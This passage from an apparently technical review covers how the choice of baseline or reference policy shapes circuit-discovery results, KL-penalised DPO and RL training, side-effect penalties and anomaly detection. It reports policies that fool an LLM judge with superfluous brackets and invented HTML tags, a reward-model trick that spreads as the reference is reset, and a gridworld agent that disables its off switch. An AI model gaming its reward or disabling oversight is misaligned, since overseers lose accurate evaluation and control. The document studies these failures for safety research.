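Other findings hardly change with the baseline. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that is shown sums whose answers are one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and continues the pattern on new sums. With certain attention heads ablated, the model gave the ordinary answer in 100% of cases and the answer that was one too high in 0%, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages over 100 ordinary sums, or values matched to each problem. Scores of 0% and 100% can't show small differences between the methods, but the main conclusion didn't depend on which replacement values were used.

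*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero ablation on six tasks and five language models, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. One conclusion was that removing the attention heads and MLPs most important for one task hurts that task about as much as removing those most important for another task. The choice of method for scoring components had a larger effect. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

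The most detailed evidence of stability comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), a study of ESM-3, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, exactly or with a few differences. If one amino acid is hidden in one copy, the model can predict it from the other. Pomerants and colleagues wanted to find the circuit that does this, so they needed a counterfactual that showed how the model behaves without a repeat.

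They tried ten ways of changing the second copy and compared the circuits from four that strongly reduced the model's accuracy:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution
- replacing half of them with the least likely substitutes
- putting the amino acids in random order
- hiding all of them

For each counterfactual, they ranked the attention heads and MLPs by importance and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The counterfactual affects faithfulness in two ways. It supplies the replacement values, and it sets the 0% point, which is the model's performance when every component is replaced.

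Replacing every amino acid with its most likely substitute gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. These circuits contained about 14% of the model's components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate repeats. Replacing half of the amino acids with unlikely substitutes gave circuits of similar size for exact repeats but larger ones for approximate repeats.

The mechanism seemed to change much less. Pomerants and colleagues calculated recall, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. The smallest circuits were largely contained in the others, especially for approximate repeats. Size could partly explain this, since a larger circuit contains more of any other circuit by chance. They therefore also tested circuits found with one counterfactual using replacement values from another. These circuits were about as faithful as those found with the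 second counterfactual, even when they were smaller. This is stronger evidence than recall, because a circuit without the necessary components would have failed the test.

The individual neurons also overlapped. Of those found for approximate repeats with the most likely substitutes, 83.3% appeared again when Pomerants and colleagues used random order. Among neurons that responded to specific biological properties, such as groups of similar amino acids, the figure was 73.5%. This check mattered because the first counterfactual is based on biological similarity and might have favoured such neurons. Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the search five times with the same counterfactual and different samples of proteins, only about 36% of the neurons found at least once were found in four or more searches.

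Random variation of this kind can make two references seem to disagree. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. Repeated searches with the same group also gave different circuits that did the same job. Differences between circuits therefore don't necessarily show that the model works in different ways. As a check, the researchers trained small models to solve a task by two separate mechanisms, and their tests did detect a difference in function.

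The protein study and the study of the indirect object circuit are compatible. All four protein counterfactuals were meant to show how the model behaves without a repeat, and Pomerants and colleagues had already excluded counterfactuals with weak effects. Their results show that a finding can be stable across several good ways of testing the same thing. Using zeros tests something different from using means over sentences with different names, as Miller and colleagues point out, because only zeros also remove the information that the next word should be a name.

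### Certifying a circuit for a whole range of replacements

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit works for a continuous range of replacement activations, which researchers can't do by testing values one at a time. They call a circuit robust if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's output when any values from that range replace the activations outside the circuit.

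The proof uses two copies of the network. The first runs the circuit on the image under study. The second runs the full network on another image, which can vary over a continuous region, and supplies the replacement values for the first. A verification program calculates limits on how far the first copy's output can move. The search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the program can prove that the output stays within the tolerance.

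On four small image networks, Hadad and colleagues compared this search with searches that used only zeros or only means. They then tested all the resulting circuits against the same continuous range.

| Images | Robust circuits with zeros | Robust circuits with means | Robust circuits with certification | Average size (zeros / means / certified) | Time for certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
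| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The 100% is guaranteed because the search accepts only robust circuits. Many circuits that worked with zeros or means failed for some other value in the range, and neither zeros nor means were consistently better. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, measured in neurons for the digits and image filters for the rest, so robustness did not require keeping much more of the network.

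Certification also helps with a problem in the search for circuits. With a fixed replacement, adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, for example if the component normally cancels out another that is still missing. A search that removes components one by one can then stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if they certify the circuit for a range of inputs and for a range of replacements that includes the activations those inputs produce. But they have to assume that combining parts of any two activation patterns in the range of replacements gives another pattern in that range. Grant and colleagues' example of activations within a circle shows how demanding this condition is.

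The main drawback is computing time. Searches with zeros or means took less than a second, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle the largest models. The researcher also still has to choose the range of replacements. A circuit may be robust to every replacement that slightly altered images can produce and still fail with values from a completely different image. Because the test checks the worst case, a circuit that fails it may still work for most replacements.

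### When references disagree

Comparing references can show that a result depends on the choice of reference, but it can't show which reference is right. Sometimes both are. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name can use zeros, and one who takes that step for granted can use means. Zhang and Nanda had a better reason to reject one result, the apparent harm done by the early head, because other experiments had already shown what that head does.

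Similarly, references may agree and still all miss the same thing. The four protein counterfactuals change only one copy of the repeated segment. A component that responds only to the other copy would have the same activation on the original and all four counterfactuals, so none of the comparisons could detect it.

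## Experiments that change the reference policy in training

To test another reference policy, researchers have to train another model instead of rerunning an analysis. They usually compare the resulting models by their benchmark scores.

### A different model as the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train two language models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, each with about 7 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. The reference in DPO is normally the model as it was before this training, but Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 3 70B. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 804 instructions against GPT-4's own. The scores are win rates in per cent, adjusted for GPT-4's preference for long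 answers.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 is by far the strongest of the references, scoring 34.40 on the same test, but it improved the Mistral model slightly less than that model's earlier version did. Mistral v0.2, which scores 20.55, raised one model's score by almost 13 points and left the other below its starting score.

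Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a reference must be compatible with the model in training. The two Mistral models come from the same base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. Compatibility wouldn't require the models to divide text into the same tokens, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 don't. The hypothesis fits all four combinations, but that is a small number, and one of them is weak evidence. As a reference, Llama 3 beat Tulu 2's own earlier version by only 0.7 points, while a win rate of 11% over 804 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.1 points if each comparison is a simple win or loss. Liu and colleagues did not measure how similar the models were. They mention KL divergence as a possible measure, but it is hard to estimate over so many possible texts.

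A simpler possible explanation for the Mistral model's best score, 20.25, is that it mainly learned to imitate its reference, Mistral v0.2, a stronger related model. The reference's own score is almost the same. The best result came at a β of 1, a hundred times the best value when the reference was the model's own earlier version, and even a β of 10 gave 18.74. A penalty that strong keeps the optimal policy close to the reference. Training the model only to imitate Mistral v0.2, without preference data, would show how much the preferences added.

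### The strength of the penalty

The scores in the table are the best that each combination reached over several values of β. With each model's earlier version as the reference, the full results were:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best value for the Mistral model made Tulu 2 worse than it had been before training.

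This sensitivity can reverse a comparison between methods. ORPO, which trains on preferences without a reference policy, scored 14.7 under comparable conditions. That is higher than the 13.42 scored by Zephyr, an earlier DPO version of the same Mistral model with a β of 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that DPO scores at a β of 0.01. The first comparison alone would suggest that the reference policy is a handicap. However, the 16.25 is the best of five settings on the benchmark itself, whereas Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from a public leaderboard. The ranking depended on β, but it remains unclear which method is better when both receive the same amount of tuning.

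A weaker penalty helped partly because a model can fit the preference data and still be more likely to give the worse answers. At a β of 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward was higher for the better answer in 71.8% of validation pairs, but the model gave that answer the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs, up from 43.5% before training. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference, so an answer can gain a lot and still be the less likely of the two.

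Suppose the reference makes the better of two answers a thousand times less likely than the worse one, and β is 1. Once training has multiplied the better answer's odds relative to the worse one by 150, DPO's gradient for that pair has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength, even though the better answer is still only about a seventh as likely. With a smaller β, the gradient fades more slowly as the odds improve. The Mistral model ranked the better answer higher in 60.5% of pairs at a β of 0.01 and in 70.4% at 0.005, although its benchmark score had dropped by then.

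Liu and colleagues link that drop to extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. Among common tokens, the one that ends an answer lost the most probability, and answers became longer as β fell. The penalty applies to the answer as a whole, so it doesn't prevent a drastic change in a single token's probability.

They also removed the reference from DPO without changing the rest of the method, so that an answer's reward depended only on its probability under the model in training. This is equivalent to using a reference that gives every possible text the same probability, as was the variety-only reward that Xiao and colleagues tried. The best score was 12.84, and answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for ordinary DPO and 205 before training. Another version, which used the probability of the answer without the instruction as its reference, scored 13.63. Both improved on the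 original 7.57, but neither matched DPO with a well-chosen β.

### References that leave out the desired behaviour

Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a larger one (distillation), then train it on preferences with the distilled model as the reference. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. Distillation tends to lose rare behaviours, and if a desired behaviour is among them, the small model hardly ever produces it, so training has little chance to reward it. The KL penalty then discourages the model from recovering it. They describe a similar problem in DPO, where the gradient can vanish when the reference makes the better answer very rare. But when training starts from the reference itself, as it does here, that happens only after the answer has become much more likely.

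The first test of the argument used points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, of which a larger model could represent six and a distilled model three or four. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Before preference training, the larger model's average reward was only slightly higher than the three-cluster model's, but it produced more than twice as many samples with nearly the maximum reward. Over 20 runs per setting, preference-training the larger model and then distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than the usual order of distilling first. Training the distilled model for longer didn't close the gap.

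Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with language models of 360 million and 135 million parameters. Their order again gave higher rewards, both with reinforcement learning and with DPO. This experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the reference, for two reasons. First, the two orders differ in the size and starting point of the model that receives preference training, as well as in its reference. Second, the reward came from a third model, which they had distilled from the 360-million-parameter model in a way that concentrates on its most probable text. The reward therefore favoured text to which the larger model already gave high probability, whereas the argument is about rare behaviour. The experiment with clusters is a better test of that argument, although it also changes both the starting model and the reference.

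### Resetting the reference during training

A fixed reference can limit a model's further improvement. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight successive training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The developers noticed that the KL term could come to dominate the objective, so that the model learned less and less. When progress stalled or test scores fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimizer state. Near the end of the first run, for example, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, then rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings.

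By the end, the average score had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. These gains don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference, because every reset also cleared the optimizer, and later runs changed the data, the reward, the number of attempts per problem and the maximum answer length.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a cleaner comparison. Its first task was summarising Reddit posts. A large reward model replaced human judges. It labelled the pairs of summaries used to train a smaller reward model, and it scored the final results. The smaller model's score was the proxy reward, and the larger model's score, called the gold score, stood in for the true reward. The researchers trained four language models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces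 those that score above the group's average. They normally reset the reference policy every 200 steps. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored a language model's summary above one written by a person.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
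| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets should do no more than weaken the penalty. If ρ is the original reference, the optimal policy after the first stage is proportional to ρ · exp(r / β). That policy becomes the next reference, so the second stage multiplies it by exp(r / β) again. After k stages the result is proportional to

ρ · exp(k · r / β)

which is the optimal policy for a single stage with the penalty weight β/k. A β of 0.3 with five stages should therefore end where a constant β of 0.06 does. In a run of each kind with Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were indeed similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No constant β that the researchers tried matched the resets. A β that fell in steps also did worse, as the opening section mentioned. This counts against NVIDIA's explanation, since a weaker penalty should also have prevented the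 KL term from dominating.

The paper's explanation is that long training between resets tends to move the model away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward and into flatter regions, where small changes make little difference to the reward. If adding a bracket to a summary raises its score a great deal, but similar summaries have similar true quality, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient grew after each reset and then shrank, and the reward model's errors on the current summaries shrank with it. The next stage therefore started from summaries that the reward model could score more accurately. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions rather than text, so the evidence for language models is this correlation and tests that penalise the gradient directly.

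The advantage of resets was smaller or absent in other experiments. With DPO on the same summaries, resets changed the win rates by less than two points in either direction. The paper suggests this is because DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit. On general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for a 0.5B model (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse for a 3B model (49.2% against 52.8%).

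### What closeness to a moving reference guarantees

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a moving reference to control the speed of training. They reward correct answers less when the reasoning is longer, which can make a model stop early and forget how to reason. To keep each change small, they penalise departures from a reference that they regularly replace with the current model. They chose the replacement interval that gave the highest accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems became 22% shorter with no loss of accuracy, but the version it was compared with also had a moving reference.

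A limit on speed is not a limit on distance. Suppose the original model uses a trick that fools the reward model in one answer out of 1,000, and the trick earns one extra point. With a β of 0.5, the optimal policy at each stage multiplies the odds of the trick by about 7.4. If the developer resets the reference after every stage, the results are:

| Stage | Answers that use the trick | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
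|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 28.8% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 74.9% | 0.45 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.16 | 6.43 |

A developer who limited KL divergence to 0.5 per stage would never see a violation, even though the final model's divergence from the original is more than six times the sum of the divergences at the five stages. This can happen because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A quantilizer's limit compounds over repeated decisions in the same way.

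No matter how many times the reference policy is reset, the optimal policy assigns zero probability to any answer that had zero probability under the original model. This constraint has little practical effect because standard language models assign some probability to every text.

The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues gives conditions under which a gain in proxy reward must bring a gain in true reward, and it could in principle apply to each stage separately. If the conditions held at every stage, the true reward would never fall. But the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the current reference, and a correlation measured on the original model's behaviour may have disappeared by the fifth stage. The higher gold scores in the summarisation experiment show that a moving reference can still work well, but they give no bound for other reward models or tasks.

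### Training without a KL penalty

The usual argument for removing the penalty is that some tasks don't need a learned reward model, whose errors the penalty protects against. If a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, there are fewer reward errors to exploit, and the penalty mainly slows training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, trained without the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

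NVIDIA argues that removing the KL penalty suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, because their reasoning has to change a great deal. Its own starting model could already reason coherently. On that model, GRPO without a penalty quickly lost most of the variety in its outputs, while a very small penalty (a β of 0.0001) preserved more of it. Two other techniques also helped, including one that gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability, so a reference policy isn't the only way to preserve variety.

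The gradient regularization paper tested removal on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answers, and the other from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained models solved.

| Reward from | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
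|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| a program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| a language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| a language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Removing the KL penalty did no harm when a program checked the answers, and it helped the smaller model. When a language model judged the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty. Models had learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The argument for removing the penalty therefore depends on how answers are checked, and a judge can be easy to fool even when it is given the correct answer.

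The last column shows gradient regularization, the paper's proposed replacement for the KL penalty. It steers training towards flat regions of the proxy reward by penalising the size of the gradient. To estimate the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes it again. Gradient regularization gave the best accuracy in all four rows. On general instructions, it also raised the 3B model's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. The mathematics comparison may be somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, because the researchers tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty, although they tuned neither penalty's strength there.

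The gradient penalty contains no reference policy, so it places no limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. The paper acknowledges that the penalty could make reward hacking worse if the proxy gives high scores to a broad, flat region of bad answers, but reports no instance of this. A KL penalty towards the original model would at least discourage the model from moving to such a region if the original model rarely produced such answers.

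### What remains after removal

Even without the KL term, the starting model still influences training. Several policies can be fully correct, and which one training reaches depends on the initial weights and on which answers happen to be sampled.

A small experiment shows how much sampling can restrict learning. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to produce sequences made from two symbols, rewarding them only when the whole sequence was correct. An untrained model gets an eight-symbol sequence right about once in 256 attempts. Early in training, around 90% of groups of 32 attempts contained no success, and those groups gave no information about which attempts were better. A behaviour that the starting model shows once in a million attempts would be far harder to find. Unlike a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the starting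 weights don't pull the model back once it has moved.

Many algorithms also use the version of the model that wrote the current batch of answers as a short-term reference. They update the model several times on that batch and limit how far its probabilities can move from that version's. NVIDIA's setting gives no further reward for raising a probability once it is 40% higher than in that version. This limit remains when a developer removes the KL term.

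In Kaddour's experiment it wasn't enough. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake.

| Length of sequence | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 |

This is a clear case of collapse after removing a penalty, but the penalty compared the model with the version that had generated the current batch. The models started from random weights, so there was no trusted original to compare them with. The result shows that a short-term reference can stabilise repeated updates on the same data, but not whether a language model needs to be kept close to the version its developers started from throughout training.

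Kaddour's own method has no KL term and no fixed reference. It takes the current model's probabilities for a group of answers, raises those of the better answers, and trains the model to match the result. The current model's probabilities therefore act as a reference within the training target. When Kaddour left them out, the error on ten-symbol sequences rose from 7.4% to over 99%.

### Safety and the choice of prompts

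Most of these results are benchmark scores, win rates or error rates. The experiment with a language model as judge comes closest to a safety test, because it compares the reward a model received with the number of problems it solved. Scores on AlpacaEval2 or in mathematics don't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or has become less honest on subjects outside its training, so a fixed reference might preserve refusals and honesty better than a moving one without the scores showing it.

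They also don't show whether the penalty limits changes in the model's answers to prompts that are rare or absent in training. The objective that Liu and colleagues start from averages both the reward and the KL divergence over the training prompts. Suppose a company trains a model to answer tax questions, and the reward favours a confident tone. The model's medical answers may become overconfident too, because the same weights produce them. A penalty computed only on tax questions limits changes to the tax answers, which the company wants to change, but doesn't directly limit changes to the medical answers. Even if 1% of the training prompts were medical, a KL divergence of 5 on those prompts would add only 0.05 to the average.

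To limit such unwanted generalisation, the company could compute the penalty on different prompts from the reward:

(average r on tax questions) − β · (average KL(π ‖ ρ) on other questions)

The model could then change freely on tax questions while the penalty kept its other answers close to the original model's. The penalty protects only the kinds of question that the company thinks to include, and on those it preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths. The reference also has to come from before the training. If the company reset it after the medical answers had become overconfident, the penalty would preserve the overconfidence.

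## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

When two references give different results on an ordinary trained network, researchers usually can't tell which result is wrong because they have no independent record of how the network works. They can create such a record by building the system themselves. Researchers have written known programs into a network's weights, designed small simulated worlds where they define good behaviour, and trained language models to misbehave in response to a chosen trigger.

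### Compiled transformers

Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, without training. One such model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used this model and a second one, which reverses lists, to test algorithms that search for circuits. Their own algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing the value that passes along each connection and permanently removing the connection if the output hardly changes.

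They also tested ACDC on three circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained language models. The table gives AUROC scores, which here measure how well the algorithm separates connections in the accepted circuit from the rest. Ties count against the algorithm, so a score can fall well below 0.5.

| Task | Source of the accepted circuit | Values from other inputs | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
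| Proportion of "x" | compiled program | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list | compiled program | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Completing Python documentation | earlier research | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Choosing a later year | earlier research | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect objects | earlier research | 0.869 | 0.539 |

Although the compiled models alone would suggest that zeros are the right replacement, Miller and colleagues found another explanation, which depends on a single connection in the proportion model. This connection runs directly from the input to an attention head and carries both the letters and their positions. The head uses only the positions, to determine which letters to count.

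Suppose the model reads "xabx", and we replace the value on this connection with its value from "bxxa". The letter at each position is different, but the head still receives the same four positions, so the output doesn't change and the connection seems unnecessary. If we use zeros instead, the position information disappears and the head can no longer determine which letters to count, so the connection seems essential.

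Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in the "true" circuit, which is correct under zero ablation. But the three algorithms they compared replaced values with ones from other inputs, or approximated the effect of doing so. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the same kind of replacement, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the algorithms to rank individual connections, as ACDC already did, instead of whole components, and this may have contributed to the result.

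Knowing the program therefore isn't enough to determine which connections belong to the circuit. Someone rebuilding the program needs the position information, while someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the letters can take it as given. The choice of replacement inputs could also change the answer. Conmy and colleagues describe scrambling the position information in theirs, because otherwise ACDC found none of the parts that depend only on position.

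The opposite pattern on the trained models may have a similar cause. The researchers who found those circuits used means or values from other inputs as baselines, which favours an algorithm that uses similar ones. Conmy and colleagues also warn that circuits found by hand probably include some unnecessary connections and miss some important ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) defines the true circuit of a compiled model in yet another way, as the attention components whose output isn't zero. This definition includes any component that gives the same nonzero output on every input, although replacing that output with its value from another input would have no effect. The paper's method scored a perfect 1.0 on four compiled tasks, but that score also depends on the definition.

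### Circuits planted by training

Compiled transformers are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they use only a small part of their capacity. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits.

They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they replaced a component's value with its value from another input, and trained the network to give the output the program would give after the same replacement. They also replaced the values of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until each one passed both tests on every validation example.

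Gupta and colleagues then checked the circuits by replacing activations with other values. When they used means, only components in the planted circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Their training method offers a more specific explanation. A component outside the circuit can contribute the same constant on every input without penalty, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. But setting the component to zero removes the constant. The planted circuit is therefore correct for the kind of replacement that the researchers used to plant it, but they never trained the network to pass tests that use zeros.

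### Baselines for side-effect penalties

A robot that is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties that discourage such damage without listing every object the robot should leave alone. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far s departs from s′. One of their measures, relative reachability, is

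d(s, s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′, z) − R(s, z), 0)

R(s, z) is 1 if the world is already in state z, lower if reaching z takes more steps, and 0 if z can't be reached. So the penalty is high when many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.

They compared three baselines:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything
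- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action

The researchers tested these in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. They decided in advance what the agent should do and scored it by a measure it couldn't observe.

In the first gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the sushi. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state with an uneaten dish is out of reach. If half of all states contain one, the penalty relative to the starting state can be as high as 0.5 at every remaining step, even though the agent didn't cause the loss. The agent therefore takes the sushi off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the person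 also eats the sushi in the baseline state, so the agent isn't penalised for it and has no reason to interfere.

In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a departure and the penalty continues for as long as it stays safe. The agent therefore collects its reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. The stepwise baseline avoids this because it penalises the rescue only when it happens. On the next step, the baseline also includes the rescued vase.

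The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the agent doing nothing more from both the current state and the baseline, and compare the two futures.

The table shows what the agent did with the version of relative reachability given above.

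| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi from the person | rescues the vase | leaves the switch alone |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi | rescues the vase, then lets it break | disables the switch |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi | rescues the vase | not tested |

Scores range from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. In the sushi world, the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase world, the inaction baseline scored 0, compared with 0.98 for no penalty. A penalty with an unsuitable baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score, so poor tuning doesn't explain the result.

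In the last column's test, the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal. The starting state was a better baseline than inaction here, so it isn't the worst choice for every purpose, even though the stepwise baseline succeeded in the first two worlds.

The measure d also affected the results. With the inaction baseline, an agent whose measure ignored how long it takes to reach a state didn't put the vase back, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so carried no penalty. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. A cruder measure, which only checked how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state, failed with all three baselines. Every way of moving the box made that state unreachable, so the penalty was the same whether the agent pushed the box into a corner or to a spot where it could still be moved.

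Krakovna and colleagues also describe a weakness of the stepwise baseline. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better definition of inaction, but it is hard to write one definition that works for every task.

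The sushi and the vase are in almost the same physical situation, each moving along a belt towards an irreversible change. The agent should save the vase but leave the sushi on the belt, because people want to eat sushi and don't want broken vases. The researchers supplied that judgement. If the sushi were spoiled, taking it off the belt would be helpful, and the baseline that failed the test would have produced the better behaviour.

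### The Alice and Bob models

The best-known anomaly detection tests with planted answers use the Alice and Bob models from the opening section. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* covered 12 kinds of question and eight language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Bob's faulty rules are meant to be plausible. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he checks whether it is east of Greenwich.

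The trusted set holds only Alice's easy questions, and the test set holds only hard questions from both Alice and Bob, so a detector that flagged every hard question would be useless. A useful detector has to rank Bob's hard questions as more anomalous than Alice's. Even with a perfect AUROC, a threshold set on the trusted set could flag Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's.

In the original experiments, detectors that used probes of the model's activations averaged AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The lowest scores were mostly on tasks where the model had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, such as naming a book's author.

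Johnston and colleagues noticed that these detectors could succeed by reacting to the name. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so any prompt with "Bob" was unusual regardless of the rule. They then used 16 names for each rule. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so all the test names were new to the detector. With the same detector on Mistral 7B, performance was no better on any task except modular addition, and often much worse. Part of the earlier success therefore probably came from the narrow range of names in the trusted set.

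The table compares some of the results by task. The 2023 scores are for one type of probe, averaged over language models. The 2025 scores are for Mistral 7B. The first is an average over many detectors, some of them weak, and the second is the best detector's score.

| Task | 2023, probes | 2025, average detector | 2025, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
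| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment of a review | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The science questions had another problem. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, while more than 99% were "false" in the test. A detector could learn that "true" is normal and then treat Alice's correct answers as anomalies. However, questions about city populations had the same kind of shift, and detectors on Mistral still averaged 0.91 on them.

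Johnston and colleagues also compared several features. Each score below is averaged over tasks. The first three rows use the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set, and the last row uses the size of the change directly.

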